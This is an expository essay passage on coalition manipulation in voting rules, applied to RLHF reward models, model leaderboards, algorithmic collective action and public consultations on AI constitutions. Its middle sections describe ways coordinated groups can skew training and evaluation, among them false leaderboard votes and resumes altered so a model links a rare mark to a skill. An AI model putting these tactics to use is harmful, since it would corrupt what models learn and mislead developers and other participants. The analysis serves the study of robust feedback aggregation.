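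An obvious manipulation can backfire. If the other two were going to vote for w, honest votes would have elected w, so the member who likes w best loses by lying. The definition requires only that the coalition knows the lie would help in some circumstances. Arribillaga and colleagues justify the definition by showing that, with at least three options, these are exactly the lies that, under every rule that leaves the same outcomes open, would benefit the whole coalition for some votes by outsiders.

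This lack of information prevents obvious manipulation by any coalition with fewer than half of the voters, provided the rule elects an option whenever more than half of all voters rank it first. The outsiders are then a majority and could elect any option, whatever the coalition reports, so its members have no basis for preferring a lie. The smallest coalition with an obvious manipulation is a bare majority when the number of voters is odd, and either exactly half or one more than half when it is even.

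Larger coalitions can manipulate because of majority cycles. Suppose three blocs of voters, any two of which form a majority, rank three options as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Whichever option wins, two of the blocs prefer the same alternative and have the votes to force it.

The argument fails with four voters and three options, because dividing four voters into three blocs leaves two blocs with one member each, and those two blocs together are not a majority. Some rules resist every obvious group manipulation in this case. A rule that gives 1 point to a ballot's first choice, t points to its second and none to its last does so exactly when t is at least 1/2 and less than 2/3, a range that includes Borda's rule. If t is lower, two voters with the same last choice can rule out that option by agreeing on a first choice. If t is at least 2/3 but below 1, three voters with identical rankings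 can rule out their second choice by having one of them rank it last. With four options, a longer cycle proves the impossibility even for four voters.

### Median rules when preferences can take any form

Arribillaga and colleagues also calculate thresholds for generalized median rules. These thresholds matter only if voters can have preferences that aren't single-peaked. Suppose three of the five club members dislike a fee of 50 dollars most. One of them wants a fee of 0 and two want 100. If they report honestly and the other two members report 50, the median is 50. If all three report 100, the fee is 100 whatever the other members report, and all three prefer that to 50.

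The largest coalition size that a rule protects against is the smallest of three numbers:

- the number of phantoms at the bottom option or the one next to it
- the number of phantoms at the top option or the one next to it
- one more than the number of phantoms at either end of the scale.

For an odd number of voters n, the plain median protects against coalitions of up to (n − 1)/2 voters, which is two voters in the club. Even one voter with unusual preferences can defeat the protection of the club's other rules, which return the lowest report, favor a default of 50 or approximate the mean. A designer who isn't sure that preferences are single-peaked therefore has a reason to choose the plain median.

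With four or more options, no generalized median rule except a dictatorship protects against coalitions of half the voters or more. With three options, the limit rises to just under two thirds. For example, a rule for nine voters could place three phantoms at the low option, two at the middle one and three at the high one. Any five voters can then rule out the low option by all reporting something else. If none of them likes the low option best, their honest reports already rule it out. A member who does like it best has no reason to join a lie that rules it out.

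In votes on a set of candidates, protection against obvious manipulation depends on how many people it takes to force a candidate in or out. With 101 voters, requiring a simple majority for each candidate protects against groups of up to 50 people. A quota of 68 votes protects only against groups of up to 33, because 34 people can keep a candidate out. A quota of one vote, as in the club with two voters, gives no protection.

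A rule can reach a high threshold by treating voters unequally. One rule lets a chosen voter decide unless all the others agree on a different option. This gives one person almost all the power, but it protects against coalitions of up to n − 2 people, far more than any majority rule can guarantee.

### What a coalition has to know

With about a million voters, one threshold is around 1,000 people and the other around 500,000. They differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the coalition knows. A coalition of 1,000 can often change a close result, but it may need to know who is ahead and by how much to be sure that a particular lie will help. A coalition of 500,001 can guarantee the outcome under majority-respecting rules without knowing anything about the other voters. The first threshold also concerns how often a coalition could succeed, while the second concerns whether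 any preferences at all would give it an obvious lie.

Most real coalitions have only partial information about how others will vote, and polls are often too imprecise to show whether a coalition will be decisive. A random poll of 1,000 people estimates the lead in an evenly divided two-way race with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. With a million voters, that is about 32,000 votes, far more than a coalition of 1,000 can overcome.

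Some lies require much less information. In the plurality example, the coalition only has to know that z cannot win. It doesn't need to know the margin, because voting for y either makes no difference or replaces x with a result its members prefer. Lies that could backfire require better information. Under Borda's rule, voters who rank a strong rival last to help their favorite may elect a third candidate whom they like even less.

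## Training one model on many people's feedback

The standard way of training language models on people's judgments, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), comes close to applying Borda's rule. People called labelers compare pairs of answers, and a developer uses their choices to train one model that many people share. Labelers who disagree about the answers are in effect voting on how that model will behave.

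### How comparisons turn into Borda scores

The developer first fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The scores are chosen to best predict the labelers' choices under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a labeler prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))). The developer then trains the language model to favor high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behavior. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions, where the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, the scores rank answers exactly as Borda's rule would. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate against randomly drawn answers equals its actual win rate, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so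 answers that win more often get higher scores. Borda's rule ranks options by the same rate, because each ballot gives an option one point for every rival it beats.

Real reward models can depart from this ideal because they must score answers that nobody has compared. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) considers scores that are a weighted sum of an answer's features. If length is the only feature and three answers have lengths of 0, 1 and 2, such a score cannot rank the middle one first, even if every labeler likes it best.

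### Two labelers and a false comparison

Suppose three labelers rank the answers x, y, z and two rank them y, x, z. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, x beats y by 8 points to 7. The two supporters of y can make y win by falsely ranking the answers y, z, x.

| Supporters of y who put x last | Points for x, y and z | r(x) − r(y) | Odds of x against y after training |
|---|---|---|---|
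| None | 8, 7, 0 | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| One | 7, 7, 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Both | 6, 7, 2 | −0.31 | 1 to 21 |

The last two columns assume that labelers compare every pair equally often, that the model gave x and y equally often before training, and that training multiplies an answer's odds by e^(10r). All the false reports are about x against z, which everyone truly likes least. Everyone reports truthfully on x against y, and three labelers still prefer x.

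If the developer picks the top-scoring answer and breaks ties in favor of x, neither supporter of y can gain by lying alone, but the two can gain by lying together. A trained model usually gives different answers on different occasions, so in this example even one person gains a lot by lying.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice. The scores then follow *Copeland's rule*, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. The two liars fail under this rule because x still beats z, three labelers to two.

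### What one strategic labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who care about how the final model behaves. Each of k labelers compares n pairs of answers. A labeler's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as an answer's length or politeness, and a strategic labeler answers as if their weights were different. The developer wants to maximize *welfare*, the average of the labelers' true rewards.

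Methods that add up the estimated rewards and choose the answer with the highest total are easy to manipulate. Suppose one answer has 1/2 of each of two features, and another has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 values only the first feature and labeler 2 only the second, each with a weight of 1. If both report honestly, the first answer wins with a total of 1 against 3/4. But labeler 1 can claim to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, which cuts the first answer's total to 1/2. The second answer then wins, which raises labeler 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4.

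The harm to others can be far larger than the liar's gain. In a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example with 11 labelers, ten put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and the last puts a weight of 1 on the second. Answer a has almost 1 unit of the first feature. Answer b has 0.01 units of the second, and slightly more of a third feature than a has of the first. Nobody values the third feature, but the last labeler claims to give it a weight of 1, so b wins. The labelers' total reward falls from almost 1 to 0.01, all of which goes to the liar.

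This example works because one labeler can report a weight as large as the other ten's combined. If the other ten felt as strongly as the method allows, that labeler could not outweigh them.

### The 1/k limit

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labelers. With 100 labelers, that is 1%. The proof turns each election into a training problem by giving every candidate answer its own feature, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

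1. If the method leaves nothing to chance, it must follow one labeler or ignore all but two answers.
2. Suppose it follows labeler 1, who values a at 1 and b at almost 1. Everyone else values b at 1 and a at almost 0. The method chooses a, which is worth about 1 in total, although b is worth about k.
3. If it ignores all but two answers, those two may be worth almost nothing to anybody.

Lotteries don't avoid the limit. Suppose k labelers each have a different favorite but share a second choice that they like almost as much. Each favorite is worth about 1 in total, and the shared second choice is worth about k. A strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that each choose between two fixed answers. The dictatorships never pick the second choice, and if enough answers could be the shared second choice, the two-answer rules will rarely pick the right one.

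### The pessimistic median

To avoid the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature independently, so the average feature values that different versions of the model can produce fill a *hyperrectangle*, or box. Under this assumption, a developer could make answers both as short as possible and as detailed as possible. The assumption is strong because many features of real text depend on one another.

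Their algorithm, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, works as follows.

1. For each labeler, find the weights that best explain that labeler's comparisons. These are the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labeler's reports.
3. Take one set of weights from each labeler's region and find the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination.
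4. Score each possible model by its reward under whichever of these medians suits it worst, and choose the model with the best score.

With unlimited data, each region shrinks to a point, and the algorithm makes each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if negative. The method is then exactly strategyproof because, as on a single scale, a labeler who wants to reverse a median's sign can't do so by misreporting.

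With limited data, estimation errors can flip a sign by accident, and a labeler may gain a little by misreporting to offset them. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i's gain is at most a constant times

κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here κᵢ is larger when labeler i's comparisons give less information about some of the models the algorithm could choose. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler roughly halves the limit if coverage stays the same. Labelers can't affect κᵢ, because the developer chooses which answers they compare.

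The bound on lost welfare has two terms, one of order √(d log(k/δ)/k) and the other of order k√((d + log(k/δ))/n), multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the best model. The first term shrinks as the number of labelers, k, increases. The second grows, so doubling k requires about four times as many comparisons from each labeler, n, to keep it constant. Any method, even one that ignores incentives, has a worst-case loss of at least order √(d/n).

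The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the mean as the number of labelers grows, which happens if the weights are spread symmetrically but can fail otherwise. Suppose 60% of labelers give humor a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The median is −1 and the mean is 0.6, however many labelers there are. The algorithm removes the humor, although more humor would increase average reward.

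### Two labelers who trade features

Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee covers labelers who act alone. The following example, which is not from their paper, tests their algorithm with unlimited data against pairs who coordinate. Suppose the model can set detail and humor anywhere from −1 to 1, and three labelers have these weights.

- Labeler 1: 3 for detail, −1 for humor
- Labeler 2: −1 for detail, 3 for humor
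- Labeler 3: −1 for each

Both medians are −1 when everyone is honest, so the model minimizes both features. Labelers 1 and 2 can each pretend to want the feature the other cares about.

| Who misreports | Detail and humor | Labeler 1 gets | Labeler 2 gets | Labeler 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −1 and −1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Labeler 1, about humor | −1 and 1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Labeler 2, about detail | 1 and −1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
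| Both | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Neither labeler can gain alone, but together they each go from −2 to 2. The method is therefore not even weakly group-strategyproof, for the same reason that the coordinate-wise median failed on the town budget. More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data. Multiplying the limit on one labeler's gain by the size of the coalition doesn't limit the coalition's gain here either, because that bound applies only to labelers who want the same thing.

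The trade raises the three labelers' total reward from −2 to 2, so it does not harm the group as a whole. If labeler 3's weights were both −5, the medians would be the same, but the trade would reduce the total from 6 to −6. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the medians.

The payoffs in the table also form a Prisoner's Dilemma, so two strangers working separately would have trouble keeping the deal. A contractor that employs both, tells them how to label and checks their work could easily enforce the deal.

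### Other ways to combine feedback

More recent work on truthful feedback also focuses on individuals. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats each question the model will face as a vote between two answers. No individual can gain by lying if the voting rule always follows a unanimous vote and never makes an answer less likely to be chosen when it gets more votes. Random dictatorship among the labelers is one such rule.

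Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this kind if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match the ones the model later faces. In their setting, the model chooses between answers much as a randomly drawn labeler would, so a labeler who falsely reports preferring z to x makes z more likely. A lone liar gained in the earlier example with x, y and z because training there pushed the model strongly towards the top-scoring answer.

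Random dictatorship fails the pair test too. If each of the three labelers above has an equal chance of deciding, labelers 1 and 2 each expect −2/3 when everyone is honest and 2/3 when both claim to want detail and humor. The lottery only reduces each one's gain from misreporting from 4 to 4/3. In the worst case, random dictatorship can also lose almost all the possible welfare, although Wojtowicz and colleagues found limited losses on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

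*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead has labelers earn influence or payment over many rounds. Its definition of truthfulness requires each labeler to do better by being honest than by misreporting, and does not mention joint misreports. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

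Another approach replaces Borda's rule with maximal lotteries. *Nash learning from human feedback* aims for a model whose answers labelers prefer at least half the time to those of any other model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) both identify this model with the maximal lottery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) extends the idea from training models to evaluating them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between these training methods and social choice are not yet settled practice.

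In the example with x, y and z, this method would always choose x, and the two supporters of y could not change that. But groups can manipulate it in other cases. Suppose one of x's three supporters is replaced by a labeler who ranks z, x, y. With honest rankings, x still wins every pairwise vote. If both supporters of y falsely rank x last, z beats x by three labelers to two, which creates a majority cycle. The method then chooses x, y and z with probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The two labelers gain if they prefer y to x by more than they prefer x to z, and neither could have created the cycle alone.

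### How much coordinated input it takes

The examples so far show that coalitions can gain, but not how large they have to be in practice. Public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes provide some evidence. These leaderboards don't train the models, but many leaderboards fit the same Bradley–Terry scores. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added votes to an archive of about 100,000 real votes on 55 models and measured how far a chosen model could rise.

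Other evidence comes from research on *algorithmic collective action*, in which people coordinate the data they give a company to change what its system learns. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, 2023) trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to recognize skills in freelancers' resumes. A group of freelancers wanted the model to associate a rare mark in a resume with a particular skill. In one version, participants added the mark and changed the skill label on their resumes. In the other, only people who already had the right label took part, and they changed only the text.

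| Coordinated input | Does it include false reports? | Effect | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False leaderboard votes | Yes | Model rises 2–3 places | Under 2% of votes |
| False leaderboard votes | Yes | Model rises up to 15–20 places | Up to about 10% of votes |
| Honest leaderboard votes on a skewed mix of prompts | No | Model rises up to 15 places | Up to about 10% of votes |
| Resumes with changed text and labels | Yes | Model reliably predicts the skill | Well below 0.5% of resumes |
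| Resumes with changed text only | No | Model usually lists the skill, but not always first | About 1–5% of resumes |

The resume experiments alter records already in the data, so the version with changed labels shows what a fixed group can achieve by lying. The leaderboard experiments instead add new votes, so their results for false votes combine the effect of lying with the effect of greater numbers. Some of the rise might have occurred if the same number of the model's admirers had joined and voted honestly. The honest votes on a skewed mix of prompts measure the effect of numbers alone. Group-strategyproofness would not prevent that influence, just as it does not prevent a faction from recruiting members.

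Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to move a leaderboard grows roughly linearly with the size of its dataset. On a leaderboard with 5 million votes, 2% would be 100,000 votes. This linear growth matches the earlier result for elections that lean one way, where a coalition needs a fixed share of the electorate.

The resume experiments needed a much smaller share because the group did not have to outweigh everyone else. It competed only with other resumes that contained the same mark, and almost none did. Hardt and colleagues call the smallest share that achieves a given rate of success the *critical mass*. If participants can change labels and the company's model fits its data perfectly, the critical mass for a success rate of S is at most

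ξ/(1 − S + ξ),

where ξ is the share of ordinary data that contains the mark. If the mark appears in one ordinary record in 10,000, a group can succeed 90% of the time with about 0.1% of the data. If participants can't change labels, but every kind of record has at least a 10% chance of carrying the desired label, the limit rises to about 0.9%. A large dataset is therefore little protection where few other people contribute similar data.

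### Competing and disorganized groups

Groups with different aims can cancel each other out. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) studied pairs of groups acting on language-model classifiers and recommender systems, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) developed a theory for any number of groups acting on one classifier. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) tested two groups on 2 million artificial records and about 878,000 census records. When their aims agreed, both succeeded almost every time. When their aims fully conflicted, the outcome depended mainly on the groups' relative sizes, as in a majority vote. A group with 35% of the participants never succeeded, and one with 65% always did. When the groups were the same size, the first group's success rate ranged from 52% to 100%,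 depending on the data and the type of classifier.

A group's size also matters less if its members don't follow the plan. Karan and Vincent (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, found that a group twice as large but with four times as much noise in its coordination can do worse than the smaller group. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) considers users who can't influence training and instead coordinate changes to what they submit to a finished system. The theory of misreporting doesn't cover this form of influence, since the rule has already produced its outcome.

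Hardt and colleagues also ask when people would choose to join the group. Suppose joining has a cost c, members get a benefit equal to the group's success rate S, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S is greater than c/(1 − γ). For example, if c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group must already be large enough to succeed more than 40% of the time. Until it reaches that size, somebody has to pay people to take part or persuade them to join at a loss. It can then grow without further help, because each new member gains by joining.

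## Public consultations on how an AI system should behave

Labelers influence a model one comparison at a time, but a developer can also ask the public what rules the model should follow. Anthropic trains its models on a document called a *constitution*, and OpenAI describes the behavior it wants in a document called the *Model Spec*. Both companies have asked members of the public what such a document should contain. Participants who care about the result may have a reason to misreport their views.

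### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, drew up a constitution from public votes in 2023. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The organizers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 each, although the paper gives the average as 34.

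The organizers supplied 21 initial statements. They removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or unclear statements and reworded others, which left 275. They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, and rewrote them as training instructions. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its existing one. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested.

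The votes determined each statement's score, while the researchers chose the scoring formula, the cut-off and the final wording.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

The formula, *group-aware consensus*, favors statements that people with different outlooks accept. Polis, the voting software, sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, so people who vote alike tend to end up together. In 2023 it found two groups. With two groups, a statement's score is

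(share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree).

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement could reach it with about 85% agreement in each group, or with 100% in one and 72.3% in the other. The formula requires much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If all of A and half of B agree with a statement, it has 90% support overall but scores only 0.5. Any 56 members of B can keep a statement below the cut-off by disagreeing with it.

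This protects minorities, but it also gives people a reason to pose as members of one. The software assigns groups based on votes, so participants can influence which group they join. In the following constructed example, 100 members of A copy B's votes on the statements that divide the two groups. The software then places them in B and leaves everyone else where they were.

| What the 100 want | How they vote on divisive statements | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Score |
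|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get a statement in | Honestly | 760 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 0.67 |
| To get a statement in | Like group B | 660 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.75 |
| To keep a statement out | Honestly | 700 of 800 | 190 of 200 | 0.83 |
| To keep a statement out | Like group B | 700 of 700 | 190 of 300 | 0.63 |

The 100 succeed both times, although they vote honestly on the statement they care about and its total support never changes. They lose little by lying about other statements, because a statement that sharply divides the groups scores badly and would probably have failed anyway. Real software might redraw the groups in response, which would make the result harder to predict.

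All 100 people may want the same thing. Like-minded coalitions cannot gain by lying under a strategyproof rule, but this rule isn't strategyproof, since one person who switches groups can tip a statement that is close to the cut-off. The fixed number of ideas creates another incentive to lie, because someone who likes two statements near the cut-off can vote against one to make room for the other.

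A developer could instead define the groups in advance, for example by age or region. Participants would then need a false identity to pose as members of another group, but the predefined groups might not match the disagreements that matter.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 recruited participants living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All participants could read English. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices.

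OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and language models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

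One automated method generated amendments and selected those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. This works like a voting rule with many possible outcomes and no dictator, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem suggests that a participant could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, a group could rank an answer last because it is a strong rival to their favorite. Whether this would change the Model Spec depends on the internal reviewers, who follow no fixed formula.

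*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) applies an explicit formula to other data from the same survey. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. In the fuller of two versions, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it.

Averaging ratings gives participants a reason to exaggerate. If 17 people rate a criterion, someone whose honest rating is 2 can raise the average by about 0.5 by reporting 10. Three people who do this together raise it by about 1.4.

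Participants have more influence over criteria they write themselves, because nobody else rates those criteria. One person's own criterion with a rating of 10 has a weight of 10, the same as a criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average. If four partners each submit the same demand in different words and rate their own version at 10, the combined weight is 40, compared with about 14 if all four rated a single shared criterion at 10. The shorter version of the dataset makes this tactic harder by merging duplicates and keeping at most four criteria per prompt, with some human review. Hitzig and colleagues offer the scores as a research tool, and they do not determine OpenAI's rules.

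### Agents and citizens' committees

AI agents can also represent people who lack the time to take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) had 746 people help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Participants tried three methods: joining a discussion themselves, sending an AI agent that had interviewed them, and giving an interview to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. In the direct discussions, each participant was the only human among four agents playing other people, and so had nobody to collude with. An AI drafted the budget under all three methods, and the results were experimental.

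Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented invented people. Clients got a budget closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write more or be less cooperative, neither of which involves a false report. Stating their preferred figures also helped, but exaggerating them helped less, so the AI that drafted the budget did not reward exaggeration as averaging the figures would. Anthis and colleagues randomized each agent's instructions independently, so the experiment does not show what a coordinated group could achieve.

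In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent process for revising the constitution of a national AI model, with Denmark as their example. Any citizen can propose a rule or claim that an existing one is contested, and a committee decides. They tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the seats went to developers, all assumed to be honest, and half to randomly drawn citizens.

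The process counted as robust if at least 95% of runs ended with a constitution in which at least 90% of the rules were harmless. It met this standard when up to 55% of citizens proposed harmful rules in bad faith, or when up to 80% flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement.

Most of the protection against harmful rules comes from the developers' seats. A harmful rule needs 25 votes to pass. Bad-faith members vote for it 95% of the time, and honest members vote for it by mistake 15% of the time. With b bad-faith members, it gets 0.95b + 0.15(50 − b) votes on average, which reaches 25 when b is about 22. If all 50 seats went to randomly drawn citizens, b would average 22 when 44% of citizens acted in bad faith. Reserving half the seats for honest developers raises that threshold to 88%. The simulated process starts to fail well below 88%, partly because an unlucky draw can give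 bad-faith citizens more seats than their share.

Even a group-strategyproof mechanism would not stop citizens from voting for harmful rules they actually want, because they are not misreporting their preferences. False claims of disagreement are misreports, and they do harm by causing delays. Averaged over all shares of bad-faith citizens, these claims left 2,737 items waiting for review, compared with 444 when bad-faith citizens proposed harmful rules. The committee granted only 46% of genuine claims of disagreement when bad-faith citizens made false ones, compared with 83% when they proposed harmful rules.

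### Samples, secrecy and staff review

None of these ways of combining answers is guaranteed to prevent manipulation by coalitions. In the real consultations, protection came mainly from how the organizers ran them.

Inviting a sample of participants makes it hard for an organized group to fill a consultation with its own members. A random sample of 1,002 from about 260 million US adults would include, on average, fewer than one member of an organization with 100,000 members, whereas all 100,000 could vote on an open website. However, survey companies usually recruit from volunteers, so a determined group could sign up in advance. Sampling also doesn't reduce a large movement's share of the vote. If 10% of adults follow a movement, about 100 of the participants will too, and a published voting guide could coordinate their votes even if they never meet.

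Assigning each participant a small share of the questions can keep coalition members who get into a consultation from answering the same ones. OpenAI's participants each saw at most 20 of roughly 1,000 prompts. If OpenAI assigned prompts at random, two coalition members who saw 20 each would have had 0.4 prompts in common on average. About 17 people reviewed each prompt, so a coalition of 50 among the 1,000 participants would have had, on average, fewer than one member reviewing any given prompt.

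Keeping answers secret makes deals hard to enforce, because partners can't check one another's answers. Publishing anonymous answers, as the organizers of the 2023 and 2025 exercises did, weakens this protection, because partners can agree in advance on an unusual phrase or pattern of votes and look for it in the data.

Staff review can overrule an honest result as well as a manipulated one. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback is one source of ideas, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final version. Staff have also written the rules at Anthropic. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, mentions helping to write the company's January 2026 constitution as an employee, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the document as about 80 pages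 long. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that developers have explored democratic approaches to alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

People have little reason to organize a coalition while a consultation is only advisory. If the results became binding, the rewards for manipulation would grow and staff could no longer reject a suspicious outcome, so the rule for combining responses would matter much more.

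### Whether opinions fit on a single scale

Taking the median would itself protect against group manipulation if the options lay on a scale and people's preferences were single-peaked. How readily the system refuses requests, its political slant and the length of its answers all look like possible scales, but none of these consultations set out to test whether preferences on them are single-peaked.

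The 2023 votes show which statements people accepted, not how they would rank different levels of caution. Polis maps participants in two dimensions as its standard method, so the number of dimensions is not a finding about their opinions. Huang and colleagues found little polarization. Their index runs from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when votes split evenly, and the median statement scored 0.25. People can agree this broadly whether or not their preferences are single-peaked.

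The later survey suggests that one scale can't describe all the disagreements. Hitzig and colleagues mention disagreements over whether to take a stance or stay balanced, be warm or direct, and refuse or engage. Preferences could still be single-peaked on each of these separately. On a question about universal basic income, respondents on average favored presenting arguments on each side and opposed taking a clear, one-sided stance. This is consistent with a single scale from balanced to one-sided, but averages don't show whether each person's preferences on that scale are single-peaked.

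OpenAI has published its survey data, so researchers could test whether the rankings are single-peaked. In single-peaked rankings, only the two ends of the common order can come last, so a prompt fails the test if three different answers each come last for somebody. But the four answers to a prompt may differ in several ways, so a failure would reveal little about caution or length. A better survey would ask people to rank five versions of one answer that differ only in length or caution.

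Some preferences about how an AI system should behave are probably not single-peaked. A person may prefer either full help or a clear refusal to a vague half-answer, or prefer either one sentence or a thorough explanation to something in between. Preferences about political slant seem more likely to be single-peaked, since someone who wants a strong slant one way will probably prefer balance to a slant the other way.

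### One setting and two linked settings

Suppose a developer asks 101 people how long the default answer to a simple factual question should be. Forty want 50 words, 21 want 120 and 40 want 400, so the median is 120. If the developer uses the median and preferences are single-peaked, no coalition can gain by misreporting. The 40 who want 400 words could raise the mean from about 203 to 441 by reporting 1,000, but the median would stay at 120. But if 11 of them prefer 50 words to 120, their preferences are not single-peaked, and they can lower the median to 50 by reporting 50.

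Now suppose that 101 people set the model's caution, from 0 to 10, on two topics in the same consultation.

| Participants | Preferred caution on medical questions | Preferred caution on computer security |
|---|---|---|
| 30 nurses | 2 | 8 |
| 30 programmers | 8 | 2 |
| 41 others | 8 | 8 |

Both medians are 8 if everyone is honest, but they fall to 2 if the nurses and programmers all report 2 for both topics. If each of them counts a gap on their own topic three times as heavily as a gap on the other, misreporting lowers each one's loss from 18 to 6. The other 41 participants end up 6 points from what they want on both topics.

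Each topic needs 51 reports of 2, so at least 21 programmers must lie about medical questions and at least 21 nurses about security. Forty-two strangers in an invited sample would find this difficult to arrange, but two professional associations could do it by publishing voting guides. If the developer gave each topic to a separate sample, no coalition within one sample could gain on that sample's topic, though the associations could still trade votes across the two samples.

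Settings can also be linked because a person's preference on one depends on the other. Suppose participants decide by majority whether the model should answer risky medical questions, and separately whether its answers should carry a warning. One participant wants answers with a warning, but would rather the model refused than answered without one. If the others are evenly split on whether to answer and most of them vote against warnings, this participant's honest vote leads to answers without a warning, the result they like least. They would do better by voting for refusal, so separate majority votes are not even strategyproof here.

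The developer can avoid this by asking a single question with three options, ordered from most to least cautious: refuse, answer with a warning, or answer without one. This participant's preferences are single-peaked on that scale. If everyone else's are too, then choosing the median response again ensures that no coalition can gain by misreporting its preferences.
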